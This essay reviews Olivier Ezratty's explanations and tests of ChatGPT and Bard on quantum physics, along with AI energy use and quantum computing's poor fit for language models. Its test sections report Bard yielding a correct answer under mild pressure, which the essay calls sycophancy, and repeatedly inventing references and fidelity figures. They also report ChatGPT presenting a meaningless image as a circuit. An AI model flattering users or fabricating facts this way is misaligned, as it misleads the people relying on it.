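# Olivier Ezratty's assessments of ChatGPT and generative AI since 2022

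## Olivier Ezratty and his explanation of how ChatGPT works

Olivier Ezratty is a French engineer, author and teacher who writes mainly about quantum computers, sensors and communication links, which exploit the behaviour of single particles. Since 2023 he has also written about ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, and about generative AI more broadly, meaning software that produces text, images or code after training on existing examples. He judges these systems as a heavy user with a long career in software, but he does not build them.

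As Ezratty recounts in *English bio and background*, he earned an engineering degree at Centrale Paris in 1985 and started out working on electronic publishing at Sogitec, a subsidiary of the Dassault group. He joined Microsoft France in 1990 and stayed 15 years, becoming marketing and communication director in 1998 and head of the developer division in 2001. Since then he has advised companies and public bodies and published long, free reference books on his blog, "Opinions Libres". These include yearly reports on the CES electronics show from 2006 to 2020 and a guide for start-ups with more than 400,000 downloads. He had also written about AI at length before ChatGPT existed, in four editions of *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle* between 2017 and 2021.

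In a March 2023 interview with the founder of Lokad, a supply-chain software company, Ezratty said he became interested in quantum computing in 2015. Google, NASA and the manufacturer D-Wave were then publicising a machine supposedly 100 million times faster than a laptop, and he was sure that the people writing about it did not understand it. He gave himself until 2018 to learn to explain the subject in a one-hour talk. The project grew into 18 blog posts and then a book, *Understanding Quantum Technologies*, whose 2025 edition runs to 1,522 pages. He also teaches at the engineering school EPITA, and in 2022 he co-founded the Quantum Energy Initiative, a group that studies the energy use of quantum technologies. In the Lokad interview, he said he looks for what announcements leave out. If a laboratory boasts of a better qubit (the quantum counterpart of a bit) but gives no error rate, he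 infers that the error rate is probably poor.

Ezratty (2024) wrote in a blog post of 26 January, *How can AI, LLMs and quantum science empower each other?*, that the original version of ChatGPT, 3.5, gave him "underwhelming results". He changed his mind after a closer look at ChatGPT 4.0, which came out in spring 2023, and at Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. By September 2023 he was using ChatGPT enough to list his experience with it among the additions to that year's edition of his book, *Understanding Quantum Technologies 2023* (Ezratty, 2023). His full account followed that winter, after three months' work, in *How AI, LLMs and quantum science can empower each other?*, a paper for quantum scientists with little background in machine learning. In it, he explains how a chatbot works before judging what it is good for.

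### From a prompt to an answer

Ezratty begins by distinguishing GPT-4 from ChatGPT, which people often confuse in everyday talk. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT is the chatbot that users talk to, and it combines the model with the image generator DALL-E, programs that steer the dialogue or filter it for safety, and plug-ins from other companies.

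The model works on numbers, so software first cuts the user's text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It then converts every token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. A French word and its English equivalent therefore end up near each other, which makes embeddings useful for translation. In the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network), each embedding has 12,288 numbers. OpenAI has not disclosed the embedding size for GPT-3's successor, but Ezratty guesses it is larger.

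The network uses the embeddings to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Ezratty's example is "The sky is", where "blue" is a likely continuation. The chatbot picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The network is a transformer, a design that a Google team invented in 2017. Its attention mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the earlier text that matter most for the next token. The context window limits how much earlier text the model can use. Ezratty puts it at 32,000 tokens by default for GPT-4 and up to 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, the November 2023 version.

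During pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, by adjusting its weights whenever a prediction is wrong. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Ezratty calls this stage "supervised" in one sentence and "self-supervising", the usual term, in the next. His only figures for GPT-4's size come from leaks, which range from 2.6 to 13 trillion tokens of training text and from 1.5 to 1.8 trillion parameters.

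After pretraining, a language model can continue text but is not yet trained to answer questions. Fine-tuning narrows this gap by training the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In instruction tuning, a type of fine-tuning, the dataset pairs instructions with ideal responses. Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge answers, a separate reward model is trained to predict their judgements, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score well. Ezratty describes this as the way developers discourage misleading or offensive replies and build in ethical rules. However, RLHF can also reward fluent wrong answers, because people may prefer them.

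ChatGPT also used tools outside the language model. When Ezratty wrote his paper, its training data stopped in April 2023, and it could query the Bing search engine for more recent facts. It could also write a short Python program for a mathematical problem, run it and report the output. Ezratty gives a large role to agents, by which he means programs that use the language model as a tool, sending it their own prompts to plan a task or check constraints. He expected such additions to improve chatbots in specialised fields more than the model itself would.

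### Retrieval-augmented generation

The addition he explains most fully is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. He knew of no chatbot specialised in quantum science, so he proposed using RAG to build one on the more than 142,000 quantum papers in the arXiv preprint archive.

In his diagram, the designer starts well before anyone asks a question, by collecting the documents and converting them to clean text, which is easier from Word or LaTeX files than from PDFs. Software then cuts the text into chunks of a sentence, a paragraph or more. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers like those described above, and a vector database stores and indexes the vectors.

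When a user asks a question, the system may rewrite or expand it and pick out keywords and names. It computes a vector for the question and looks for the chunks with the closest vectors. It then removes irrelevant chunks, and reorders and merges the rest. The system combines the retrieved material, the question and some instructions into a prompt, and the language model writes the answer. In more sophisticated versions, a query parser sends the parts of a question that need only general knowledge directly to the model.

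In the diagram, the retrieved material reaches the language model as vectors, and only the model's output is decoded into text. Working systems normally store the text of each chunk with its vector and put that text into the prompt instead, because the vector serves as an index entry, not a compressed copy of the passage. This mistake does not affect the main idea.

Ezratty likes this method because the answer can include its sources, and because the operator can update the database every day or week while the model itself stays unchanged for about a year. He also expects fewer hallucinations, which are false statements or non-existent references that a model presents as fact. He tried something similar by splitting *Understanding Quantum Technologies* into parts and loading them into a "custom GPT", a ChatGPT feature that answers from a user's files and accepted at most 20 documents of 300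 pages each. The search results were unsatisfactory, and it could not, for example, produce lists of quantum hardware companies. He does not say why, but the failure is roughly what one would expect. Retrieval gives the model a few passages that resemble the question, while the 2023 edition of the book describes 665 vendors by Ezratty's count, so a complete list would need material from hundreds of places at once.

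### Perplexity

Whatever surrounds it, the model still predicts text, and perplexity measures how well it does so. The tester takes a passage the model has not seen, goes through it token by token, and notes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens w₁ … w_N, with natural logarithms:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average is 0.92, and exp(0.92) is about 2.5. The model's average uncertainty was therefore equivalent to a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1.

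Ezratty calls perplexity a low-level metric and distinguishes it from more elaborate question-and-answer tests, such as the MMLU benchmark. The difference matters for his discussion of errors because perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. If the test passages repeat a popular misconception, a model that assigns it a higher probability gets a better score.

### Why chatbots err, according to Ezratty

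Ezratty writes that understanding why these systems fail is "quite easy at first glance", and his short answer is that a chatbot produces a "texts mashup with no logic". He reports a more polite version from other researchers, who hold that language models cleverly remix human writing and will need some form of symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to explicit facts, before they become intelligent. On this view, a chatbot returns the average of its sources. Ezratty cites Chris Ferrie, who found that ChatGPT repeated the stock explanations of quantum computing, including their mistakes. He also worries about a loop in which websites publish machine-written articles and later models train on them.

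Bad sources cannot explain why a model cites a paper that nobody wrote, so Ezratty attributes this to a lack of structured knowledge. A knowledge graph records facts as explicit links (this author wrote that paper), so a program can look up a link and find it missing. A language model has no such record. It has learned what references look like, with plausible names, a plausible title and a year, and it can extend the pattern without, as he puts it, verifying that the thing exists. This seems unsurprising to me, because the same prediction process produces both real and invented references. However, Ezratty uses "hallucination" broadly, to cover ordinary wrong answers and hasty generalisations as well as invented papers, and these need not have the same cause.

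Ezratty's boldest claim is that chatbots extract their "apparent reasoning" from their training data and do not create it as they go. In the blog post he calls this "static" reasoning, as opposed to the "dynamic" kind he thought the systems lacked. He therefore denies that they are generically deductive (applying existing rules) or inductive (generalising from cases). In his view, a chatbot can solve a problem if the relevant pattern of argument was in its training texts, or if developers added it by fine-tuning or through agents. Otherwise it produces something that only looks like an argument. He blames this, for instance, for Bard's failure to stick to the right answer when asked whether the atom rubidium 87 is a boson or a fermion, which can be worked out by counting particles.

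Ezratty knew of contrary evidence. Researchers had reported "emergent capabilities", abilities that appear once a model reaches a certain scale and that its makers neither programmed nor anticipated. His examples include translating between languages, breaking a problem into smaller parts and picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Some researchers took such abilities in mathematics and programming as a sign of a kind of understanding gained from text alone. Ezratty leaned towards a more modest explanation. He thought that much of this may be learning from the context of the prompt, that badly designed tests can exaggerate it, and that most of what impresses users comes from fine-tuning and the software around the model. Still, he expected further breakthroughs and "some form of advanced intelligence".

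### How well the explanation holds up

Ezratty's explanation of prediction, training and retrieval is a sound introduction. His explanation of reasoning is now the most outdated part, though some of its flaws were there when he wrote it.

Ezratty uses the term "chain of thought" too broadly. It usually means the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before giving 408. The steps help because they become part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so it can build on its partial results. Ezratty mentions that prompting or fine-tuning can bring this about, but he then describes chain of thought as turning the prompt into tokens, working out its context, applying attention, retrieving the relevant training data and generating the response. Nearly all of that happens in any answer,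 with or without written steps. The model also works from weights shaped by its training data, from which it can sometimes reproduce passages, rather than retrieving the data as a database would.

The wording matters because Ezratty repeatedly credits chain of thought when ChatGPT does better than Bard. If the term covers the whole process, crediting it explains very little about why ChatGPT did better. It may be relevant that ChatGPT produced his table of the data sources behind a chatbot, which has a row for chain of thought, and that he then added to it.

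The claim that chatbots only replay patterns is also hard to test in the form he gives it, because OpenAI and Google did not publish their training data. Any answer, good or bad, can be explained by assuming that the data did or did not contain the right pattern. The claim also did not quite fit the product he was using. When ChatGPT wrote a program and ran it, the computer calculated the result afresh, wherever the code came from. He also describes Tree of Thoughts, a technique that searches through partial solutions to a problem, and such a search can find a combination of steps that no training text contains.

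Later training methods weakened the claim much further. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described such a method in its January 2025 paper on the model R1. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. For one version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used no human-written solutions at this stage. RLHF, the kind of reinforcement learning in Ezratty's account, rewards answers that people like, whereas this method mainly rewards correct ones. A model can thus learn habits of reasoning, such as going back to check a step, through trial and error. "Static" describes this process poorly, and the limit Ezratty set on what language models could do without symbolic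 AI no longer applies to the systems in use.

His explanation of invented references holds up better because it didn't depend on the claim about reasoning. A model can get very good at problems whose answers a program can check and still have no record of which papers exist. As he said, it needs a search tool or a document database for that.

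## His tests of ChatGPT and Bard in December 2023

Ezratty questioned chatbots on his own subject to find out what they could do for physicists. His paper describes 14 of the scenarios he tried, ranging from textbook topics such as superposition and entanglement to supplier lists, researchers' biographies and the prospect of a "quantum winter", a collapse of interest and funding. He put most of them to ChatGPT 4.0, some to Bard, and an occasional question to Llama 2, Meta's free model. The conversations took place between November 2023 and January 2024, mostly in late December, and about sixty pages of transcripts follow the paper. He also rated the tasks from 1 to 10 in a bar chart, which ChatGPT drew because he could not get Excel to do it. He expected to redo most of the tests within a year, and the makers have long since replaced the products he tested.

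Ezratty fairly calls these tests "anecdotal evidence". He reports no repeated runs apart from a second round on one topic, although a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. He marked the answers himself, knew which chatbot had written them, and gave no marking scheme. He also had no control group, such as students answering the same questions with a search engine. Only three of the 18 printed transcripts have both chatbots answering the same question, so the tests are a weak basis for comparing ChatGPT and Bard. He judged ChatGPT better on one of these questions, Bard better on another, and the third a draw. Readers can check his marks against the printed conversations, and some look too generous.

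### Rubidium-87

Philippe Grangier, a French quantum physicist, suggested asking whether the atom rubidium-87 is a boson or a fermion, as Ezratty acknowledges in his blog post. (The two kept discussing the subject. Ezratty (2026), in *l’intelligence artificielle dans la pratique scientifique*, a talk at a day devoted to Grangier, lists language models and then AI among the topics of their exchanges.) Bosons can share a quantum state and identical fermions cannot. Protons, neutrons and electrons are all fermions, and an atom with an even number of them in total behaves as a boson. Rubidium is element 37, so the neutral atom has 37 protons and 37 electrons. The 87 counts protons and neutrons together, which leaves 50 neutrons:

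37 + 50 + 37 = 124

The total is even, so rubidium-87 is a boson. Bard gave this answer at first, but when Ezratty said he had heard the atom was also a fermion, Bard apologised and agreed, giving explanations about odd and even numbers that contradicted each other.

Ezratty blames some inconsistent web pages as well as the lack of reasoning. The question is easy to get wrong, since the nucleus alone has 87 particles, an odd number. But the conversation tests both whether Bard can count and whether it keeps its answer when challenged. Bard gave up the right answer under mild pressure, a weakness that AI researchers call sycophancy, and a system that counts perfectly could still do that. To separate the two, he would have needed to ask the question in several fresh conversations without contradicting the answer.

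### References and machines that did not exist

Bard invented references when Ezratty asked it to explain three types of bosonic qubits and provide a bibliography. Bosonic qubits store a quantum bit in an oscillation, for instance of microwaves in a cavity. Bard's first list included a 2001 article by Gottesman, Kitaev and Preskill in *Physical Review A*, "Encoding quantum information in optical coherent states". The three published in that journal that year, but their article is called "Encoding a qubit in an oscillator". Ezratty asked for newer references, then for references after 2020, and got lists that attached plausible titles to real physicists and journals. He objected that they were all fake. Three times, Bard apologised and supplied a "corrected" list with more invented references.

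ChatGPT did much better on the same question. Ezratty suggests that safeguards such as fine-tuning, human feedback and chain of thought may explain this. The transcript points to a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT was searching the web. One of its replies mentions "a quick search", and one of its references appeared in a journal issue from the last quarter of 2023, months after its training data ended. If Bard was answering without a search, as its lists suggest, the test is weak evidence of which model was more truthful. ChatGPT's references also needed checking. It recommended a well-known paper on surface codes, a different approach to error correction, as a source on "cat qubits", one of the three types. When Ezratty asked it to put all seven references from one reply in a standard bibliography format, it returned only five.

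Bard's tables of gate fidelities were worse. Gate fidelity measures how closely an operation on qubits matches the intended one, so at 99% roughly one operation in a hundred goes wrong. In a November table of commercial machines, the figures in the last six rows fall by exactly 0.1 percentage points per row in both columns. Real measurements from six unrelated companies are unlikely to show such a regular pattern. Ezratty does not mention it, but he found many other errors, such as IBM's Osprey processor listed under the British company OQC.

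He tried again on 21 December. Bard now gave Google's Sycamore processor a two-qubit fidelity of 97.4%, against 99.5% in November. It also gave gate fidelities for D-Wave's Advantage, which has no gates because it is an annealer, a machine that lets its qubits settle into a low-energy state representing the answer. Other rows covered Horse Ridge, an Intel control chip; Zapata, a software company; and PsiQuantum, which had not yet delivered a computer. Bard fixed each of these rows only after Ezratty objected. After he objected to the PsiQuantum figures, it at first described them as the company's internal estimates.

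Near the end, Ezratty remarked that the two-qubit fidelity of IBM's Eagle was closer to 99.3% than to the 99.7% in the table. Bard changed that figure, but it also changed Sycamore's to 99.3%, which he had not asked for and does not comment on. His corrections therefore removed the errors he had noticed but could also introduce new ones.

### Where the marks look generous

On superposition, Ezratty writes that ChatGPT avoided the pitfall of saying that a quantum object is in two places at once. But its first reply states that particles "can exist in multiple states or locations simultaneously", with a caveat about the limits of ordinary language. It called the idea a misrepresentation only after he asked whether it was one, which is a somewhat leading question. He was right this time, but ChatGPT may simply have been agreeing with him, as Bard did about rubidium.

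Ezratty also marked Bard generously. He asked both chatbots about the difference between MBQC and FBQC, using only the abbreviations. Measurement-based quantum computing measures a large entangled state piece by piece, while fusion-based quantum computing, PsiQuantum's variant, joins small entangled states. ChatGPT first explained fault-tolerant computing, then something it called "Fiber-Based Quantum Computing", and reached the right subject at the third attempt. Ezratty says Bard answered well straight away. Bard did recognise the term, but it added that the number of fusion operations grows exponentially with the size of the computation. If that were true, the method would lose the advantage that makes a quantum computer worth building.

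He was stricter about speedups. ChatGPT listed Grover's search algorithm with Shor's factoring algorithm as exponentially faster than ordinary methods, but Grover's speedup is only quadratic. It finds one item among a million in on the order of a thousand steps, compared with hundreds of thousands for an ordinary search. Ezratty infers that the model may have been trained on too little good material about quantum algorithms. ChatGPT's reply also wrongly implies that an algorithm that ends in a single definite string of bits used no superposition along the way, a deeper confusion that he does not mention.

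### Inventories, drawings and code

ChatGPT's lists of components deserve more of the praise. It listed the important properties of single-photon sources and detectors, and the materials in superconducting qubits (niobium, aluminium, tantalum and others) with their uses and drawbacks. It also described the circulators and amplifiers used to read out qubits. Some first replies were vague, but ChatGPT gave figures for photon detectors when Ezratty asked for them, such as efficiencies from about 50% to over 90%. He found that such answers may not teach experts anything new, but help them structure what they already know.

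He adds that users need enough background to check the results quickly. For example, ChatGPT's list of six sellers of single-photon sources included Single Quantum, which makes detectors, with the claim that these could also act as sources "under certain configurations". The list omitted Quandela, a French company that does make such sources.

ChatGPT did badly at drawing diagrams. When Ezratty asked for the circuit of Shor's algorithm, it passed the request to its image generator, DALL-E, which returned a decorative picture with meaningless labels. The accompanying text described the picture as a circuit with Hadamard gates, modular exponentiation and a quantum Fourier transform, and included no warning about errors. A picture of the types of qubits also had meaningless labels. DALL-E imitates the look of a diagram, and nothing in the process checked that the parts made sense.

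ChatGPT did far better when it could write a program to draw the picture. In January 2024 Ezratty uploaded a file of qubit numbers and error rates and asked for a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. The program could not read the file at first because semicolons, not commas, separated the values. ChatGPT identified the problem, skipped a faulty line and produced the plot. After several requests about colours and axes, Ezratty had, in less than five minutes, something close to a chart that had taken him many hours the previous spring. This is probably the most convincing result in the paper, because he could compare it with his own chart. But neither he nor ChatGPT went back to the skipped line, so a machine may be missing from the plot.

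His experience with other code was more mixed. ChatGPT was useful for short programs, text-search patterns and finding mistakes, but it sometimes called functions that did not exist. Ezratty would point out the error, get an apology and usually have something usable after two or three attempts, which he thought still saved time. When he asked for Shor's algorithm in Qiskit, IBM's quantum programming toolkit, the code ChatGPT produced just called a ready-made function.

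### The machines puzzle and Aaronson's exam

Ezratty also tried a well-known puzzle. If 5 machines make 5 items in 5 minutes, how many machines would it take to make 100 items in 100 minutes? The answer is 5, because each machine makes one item in 5 minutes and therefore 20 in 100 minutes. ChatGPT answered 5 and explained why. Bard answered 100 and supplied some Python code. Llama 2 answered 20 after faulty reasoning.

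He credits ChatGPT's success to additions such as chain of thought. That is possible, but the puzzle cannot show it. The usual version says that 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 items, and asks how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The answer is 5, and it is also 5 in his version, so a model that had only memorised the usual puzzle would have got his right too. A variant with a different answer would have been a better test, such as how many machines are needed to make 60 items in 100 minutes, where the answer is 3.

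Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who was then also working for OpenAI, ran a stronger test. In April 2023 he published *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!*, which used a real undergraduate exam from 2019. Ezratty reports the scores correctly. The exam was marked out of 100, with extra credit up to 120. GPT-4 got 69, the students averaged 74.4, and the best student got 108. Aaronson noted that the student average was inflated because many struggling students had already dropped the course.

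Ezratty is less accurate about where GPT-4 lost its points. He says it did badly on open questions, mathematical operations and, "of course", reasoning tasks. Aaronson reported that it did best on true-or-false and conceptual questions and worst on calculations, where it often knew which calculation to do but got it wrong. He also wrote that the exam had never been on the public internet, so simple recall is a poor explanation for the B, although the training data may have included similar questions. The result fits less well with Ezratty's view that chatbots only replay reasoning from their training texts than his summary suggests.

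### Students and consultants

At EPITA, Ezratty asked his students to write a short memo between classes, sometimes on questions he could not definitively answer himself. He says they all used search engines and chatbots, and that the memos were usually "quite bad" when the students had not done enough preliminary work. He thought he could recognise machine-written text by its flat style, its two-to-three-page length and English that was too good for the student. He also ran the memos through GPTZero, a program that tries to detect such text. He took the scores, which ranged from 48% to 90%, as the share that a language model had written.

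These scores are weak evidence. He already believed that all the students used chatbots, and he reports no comparison with memos from before ChatGPT existed, which would have shown how often GPTZero flags human-written work. Ezratty himself calls such detectors imperfect. When he asked the chatbots whether they could detect plagiarism, ChatGPT answered no, while Bard and Llama 2 answered yes, though he found that Bard could not. His remedy was to ask students for a documented bibliography, which seems sensible, since a reader can look up whether a paper exists.

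His larger fear was that students would lose the habit of analysing problems themselves. He quotes a 2023 paper on physics students by Manuel Forero and H. J. Herrera-Suárez, *ChatGPT in the Classroom*, which warns of a "potential to reduce critical thinking". The quoted passage offers only possible explanations. In his blog post, Ezratty extends the worry to professionals, who may be overwhelmed by what chatbots produce and have less time to brainstorm, memorise and be creative. The bad memos from his own classes show that students used the tool badly, but he would have had to test them later without it to find out whether they had learned less.

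Ezratty also cites a Harvard Business School study in which, he says, consultants from the Boston Consulting Group did worse than others when they used ChatGPT. His reference is a LinkedIn post arguing that the findings were more cautionary than people had reported. The study itself, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), found mixed results among 758 consultants randomly assigned to work with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks in developing and marketing a product, those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced clearly better work. The researchers designed another task, a business case combining spreadsheets with interview notes, so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. On that task, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

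Ezratty reports only the loss. His warning about groupthink is better supported, since the study also found that ideas produced with GPT-4 were more alike. The full result supports his general advice better than his summary does, because the consultants lost most where they could not tell that the chatbot had failed.

### Recycled errors and advice to users

Ezratty feared that models would learn from machine-written articles, and this loop could also increase the hype around quantum technology. He found a TechBullion article about time travel with quantum computers that seriously discusses the ethics of changing the past. He suspected that a chatbot had written it, but his only evidence was that it made no sense. A clearer example is in his own transcripts, where Bard followed its December table of largely invented fidelities with a comment that the figures were "very impressive" and praise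 for the field's progress. Publishing that reply would have added baseless optimism to the web. It is unclear how often this happened, and Ezratty knew of no study of the problem in quantum science.

For better answers, he recommends telling the chatbot about your background, asking for a narrative if you don't want bullet points, and following up when a reply is vague. He also suggests trying both ChatGPT and Bard when necessary, and using them for definitions, inventories and routine code. For anything doubtful, he advises consulting reliable sources.

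His main rule is stricter and tells users to distrust every answer at first, except on subjects where they are "already in a safe knowledge zone". Ezratty compares the user's job to post-selection, the practice in physics of keeping only the experimental runs that meet some condition. Beginners have the most to learn from a chatbot but are the least able to do this selecting, a point he makes about students. Experts are safer, but the good marks he gave for superposition and fusion-based computing suggest that even they should check answers that read well.

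## Costs, energy and hype, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT 4.0 cost $20 a month when Ezratty ran his tests, and Bard was free. OpenAI published no figures for what it spent to build the model behind ChatGPT, so in his paper Ezratty relies on what he calls "various and inconsistent leaks". According to these leaks, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 30,000 Nvidia A100 chips over a couple of months, at a cost of more than $100 million.

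Ezratty does not convert these figures into electricity, but the sum is short. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so 30,000 of them draw 12 megawatts. Over 60 days:

30,000 × 400 W × 24 h × 60 ≈ 17 gigawatt-hours

This assumes full power throughout and leaves out cooling and the rest of the servers. The leaked figures are consistent with each other, though someone could have invented them to match. Sixty days on 30,000 chips is 43 million chip-hours, so $100 million is about $2.30 per chip-hour, a plausible rental price at the time.

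Seventeen gigawatt-hours is less than a millionth of the electricity the world uses in a year, but training GPT-4 took about as much power as one of the largest scientific supercomputers. In *the energetics challenges of FTQC*, slides for a December talk on fault-tolerant quantum computers, Ezratty (2025) counted only nine supercomputers with a peak above 10 megawatts.

One training run also uses little energy compared with the fleets of chips that companies now operate. Ezratty's paper cites Mark Zuckerberg's plan for Meta to own 600,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2024, though Zuckerberg spoke of computing power equivalent to almost 600,000 H100s, the A100's successor. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H100s running nonstop would use 3.7 terawatt-hours a year, more than 200 times the estimate for training GPT-4.

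### Data centres in France and elsewhere

In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. In *Revue de presse et événements*, Ezratty (2026) lists an interview he gave that month to the science site Futura. The interview's title describes the energy challenge of Macron's project as "considérable", and Ezratty says the interview was about the planned AI data centres, in connection with the energy use of quantum computing.

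The word seems fair for the ambitions, but not for current consumption. Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a French think tank, proposed that France secure at least 5 to 6 gigawatts for AI by 2028. Running nonstop, 5 gigawatts would use 44 terawatt-hours a year, about a tenth of France's current electricity consumption. The think tank's higher target, 20 gigawatts by 2030, would use nearly 40%. Atlantico's *Voilà pourquoi l’IA n’est pas (en l’état) la catastrophe environnementale* (2026) puts all data centres at about 2% of French electricity use today.

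Worldwide, data centres also use a small share of electricity, but their consumption is growing fast. Buffard and Rochegonde (2025), writing for the French Institute of International Relations, put data centres at 1 to 1.3% of world electricity use and AI at less than 0.2%. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the total, and projected about 945 by 2030. Google said in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a service answering a billion prompts a day would take 72 days to use as much electricity as GPT-4's training is estimated to have used. Long reasoning tasks use much more than a median prompt.

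In his December 2025 slides, Ezratty uses a broader category, all information and communication technology. He puts the sector's electricity use at 1,183 terawatt-hours in 2022, or 4.8% of world demand, and says that AI data centres are driving its growth. Buffard and Rochegonde give 9% for the same sector, probably because they count more kinds of equipment. Both percentages are several times larger than AI's own share, so neither represents the energy used by chatbots.

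Ezratty also says that the sector's consumption is growing "in an uncontrolled way". That is too strong if it means that nothing limits the growth, because grid capacity does. Saillofest (2026), in *Les réseaux peuvent-ils absorber les centres de données de l’IA ?*, reports that the data centres planned in Denmark and Finland would draw far more power than those countries' grids can bear at peak load. Presumably many of them will open late or never. The shortage also forces governments to choose who gets the power. RTL's *Il n'y a pas de place pour développer l'IA* (2026) reports that Macron is about to announce new EPR nuclear reactors, partly for the AI race, and that the engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici objects to using their electricity for data centres. The think tank's 5 to 6 gigawatts would take the full output of three or four such reactors.

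### The Quantum Energy Initiative

Ezratty was already writing about the energy use of computing before his long paper on chatbots. Mazauric, Auffèves and colleagues (2023), in *Quid après les lois de Moore et de Koomey ?*, an article he co-wrote, warn that the flood of data could run into an "energy wall". They start from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

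E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching a modern transistor takes 10,000 to 100,000 times as much, so physics allows much more efficient switching. For decades the number of calculations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. Progress has since slowed, partly because very small transistors leak current.

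Better efficiency did not reduce total consumption either, because people used more computing as it became cheaper, which is known as the rebound effect. The article does not discuss chatbots, but the same could happen with them. If the energy per answer halved and people asked for twice as many answers, total consumption would stay the same.

The Quantum Energy Initiative tries to address the energy use of quantum computers while engineers are still designing them. In the December 2025 slides, Ezratty writes that energy is "usually an afterthought, like with LLMs". The group develops methods to estimate how much energy a whole machine uses, including its refrigerators, lasers, control electronics and the ordinary computers that correct its errors. It has a working group at the IEEE, an engineering association, and a project with the electricity company EDF, the research agency CNRS and two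 quantum start-ups. Ezratty counts more than 500 people in its community, in over 90 countries.

His remark about LLMs is a little harsh. AI companies pay for their electricity, so they have a reason to save it, and Google said the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. But Google published that figure almost three years after ChatGPT came out, which is late for people planning electricity grids.

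Quantum computers may need a lot of power themselves. Ezratty made rough projections for six machines that companies are developing, each scaled up to 4,000 logical (error-protected) qubits. Physics Today's *How much electricity does a quantum computer need?* gives his range as under 1 megawatt to over 100 megawatts, with most of the machines using power comparable to that of today's top supercomputers. He offers these numbers only as a demonstration, since most manufacturers do not share their machines' power consumption.

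### Why quantum computers are a poor fit for language models

In the 2024 paper, Ezratty says quantum computers could not run language models more efficiently, at least in the short to medium term. He thinks they suit hard problems with little data, such as simulating a molecule, while language models involve enormous amounts of data in both training and use.

The idea is tempting because a superposition of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, each of which can represent a number. Forty qubits would be enough for about a trillion numbers, not far short of the leaked size of GPT-4. But somebody has to load the numbers, and if they follow no simple pattern, this takes roughly as many operations as there are numbers. Ezratty puts the working speed of IBM's machines at 2 to 15 kilohertz, or 2,000 to 15,000 cycles per second, and says that machines using trapped ions can be a thousand times slower. Suppose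 a machine loads one value per cycle at the top speed:

10¹² values ÷ 15,000 per second ≈ 67 million seconds ≈ 2.1 years

A thousand loaders in parallel would need about 18 hours for a single pass. Measuring the qubits destroys the loaded state, so the weights would have to be loaded again for the next pass. A chatbot uses its weights for every token, so an answer of 100 tokens would take two and a half months. By comparison, an A100 can read about two trillion bytes per second from its own memory.

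Ezratty does not define a cycle. His range looks like IBM's measure of whole-system speed, which includes delays in the ordinary electronics. Single operations on the chip are much faster, but even a machine a hundred times faster would be too slow, because it would spend more than a week loading the trillion values once. A quantum memory that made many values available at once would change the calculation, but Ezratty wrote that nobody had built even a small prototype.

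The argument is weaker against quantum methods that need less data. In slides from April 2026, Ezratty lists reducing the data needed for machine learning among the ambitions of quantum computing. But in the 2024 paper, he wrote that most quantum machine learning experiments had used fewer than 30 qubits, too few to beat even a cheap ordinary computer, and that experiments with language had used fewer than 10. He expected machines that might do better to be at least ten years away.

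He thought AI helped quantum computing much more than the reverse, since physicists already use machine learning to calibrate qubits and correct their errors. Ordinary AI was also ahead of quantum computers on some problems they are supposed to be good at. By his figures, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the folding of proteins of up to 450 amino acids, while the record on a quantum computer was 10.

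Atlantico's *Grande perdante de l'IA, l'Europe mise sur le quantique pour s'imposer* (2026), an interview with Ezratty and the finance researcher Lionel Martellini, opens with the editors' idea that quantum technology gives Europe a second chance after it lost to the American AI giants. If Ezratty is right about loading data, a European success in quantum computing would do little for Europe's language models, though it would be valuable for other reasons.

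### Quantum-inspired compression

Ezratty is more hopeful about quantum-inspired algorithms, which run on ordinary computers but use mathematics from quantum physics. Many use tensor networks, which replace one huge table of numbers with several smaller tables whose product approximates the original. In the simplest case, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 16.8 million entries. If a 4,096 by 64 table and a 64 by 4,096 table reproduce it well enough, it can be stored as about 524,000 entries, 32 times fewer. It is hard to find smaller tables that keep the information the model needs.

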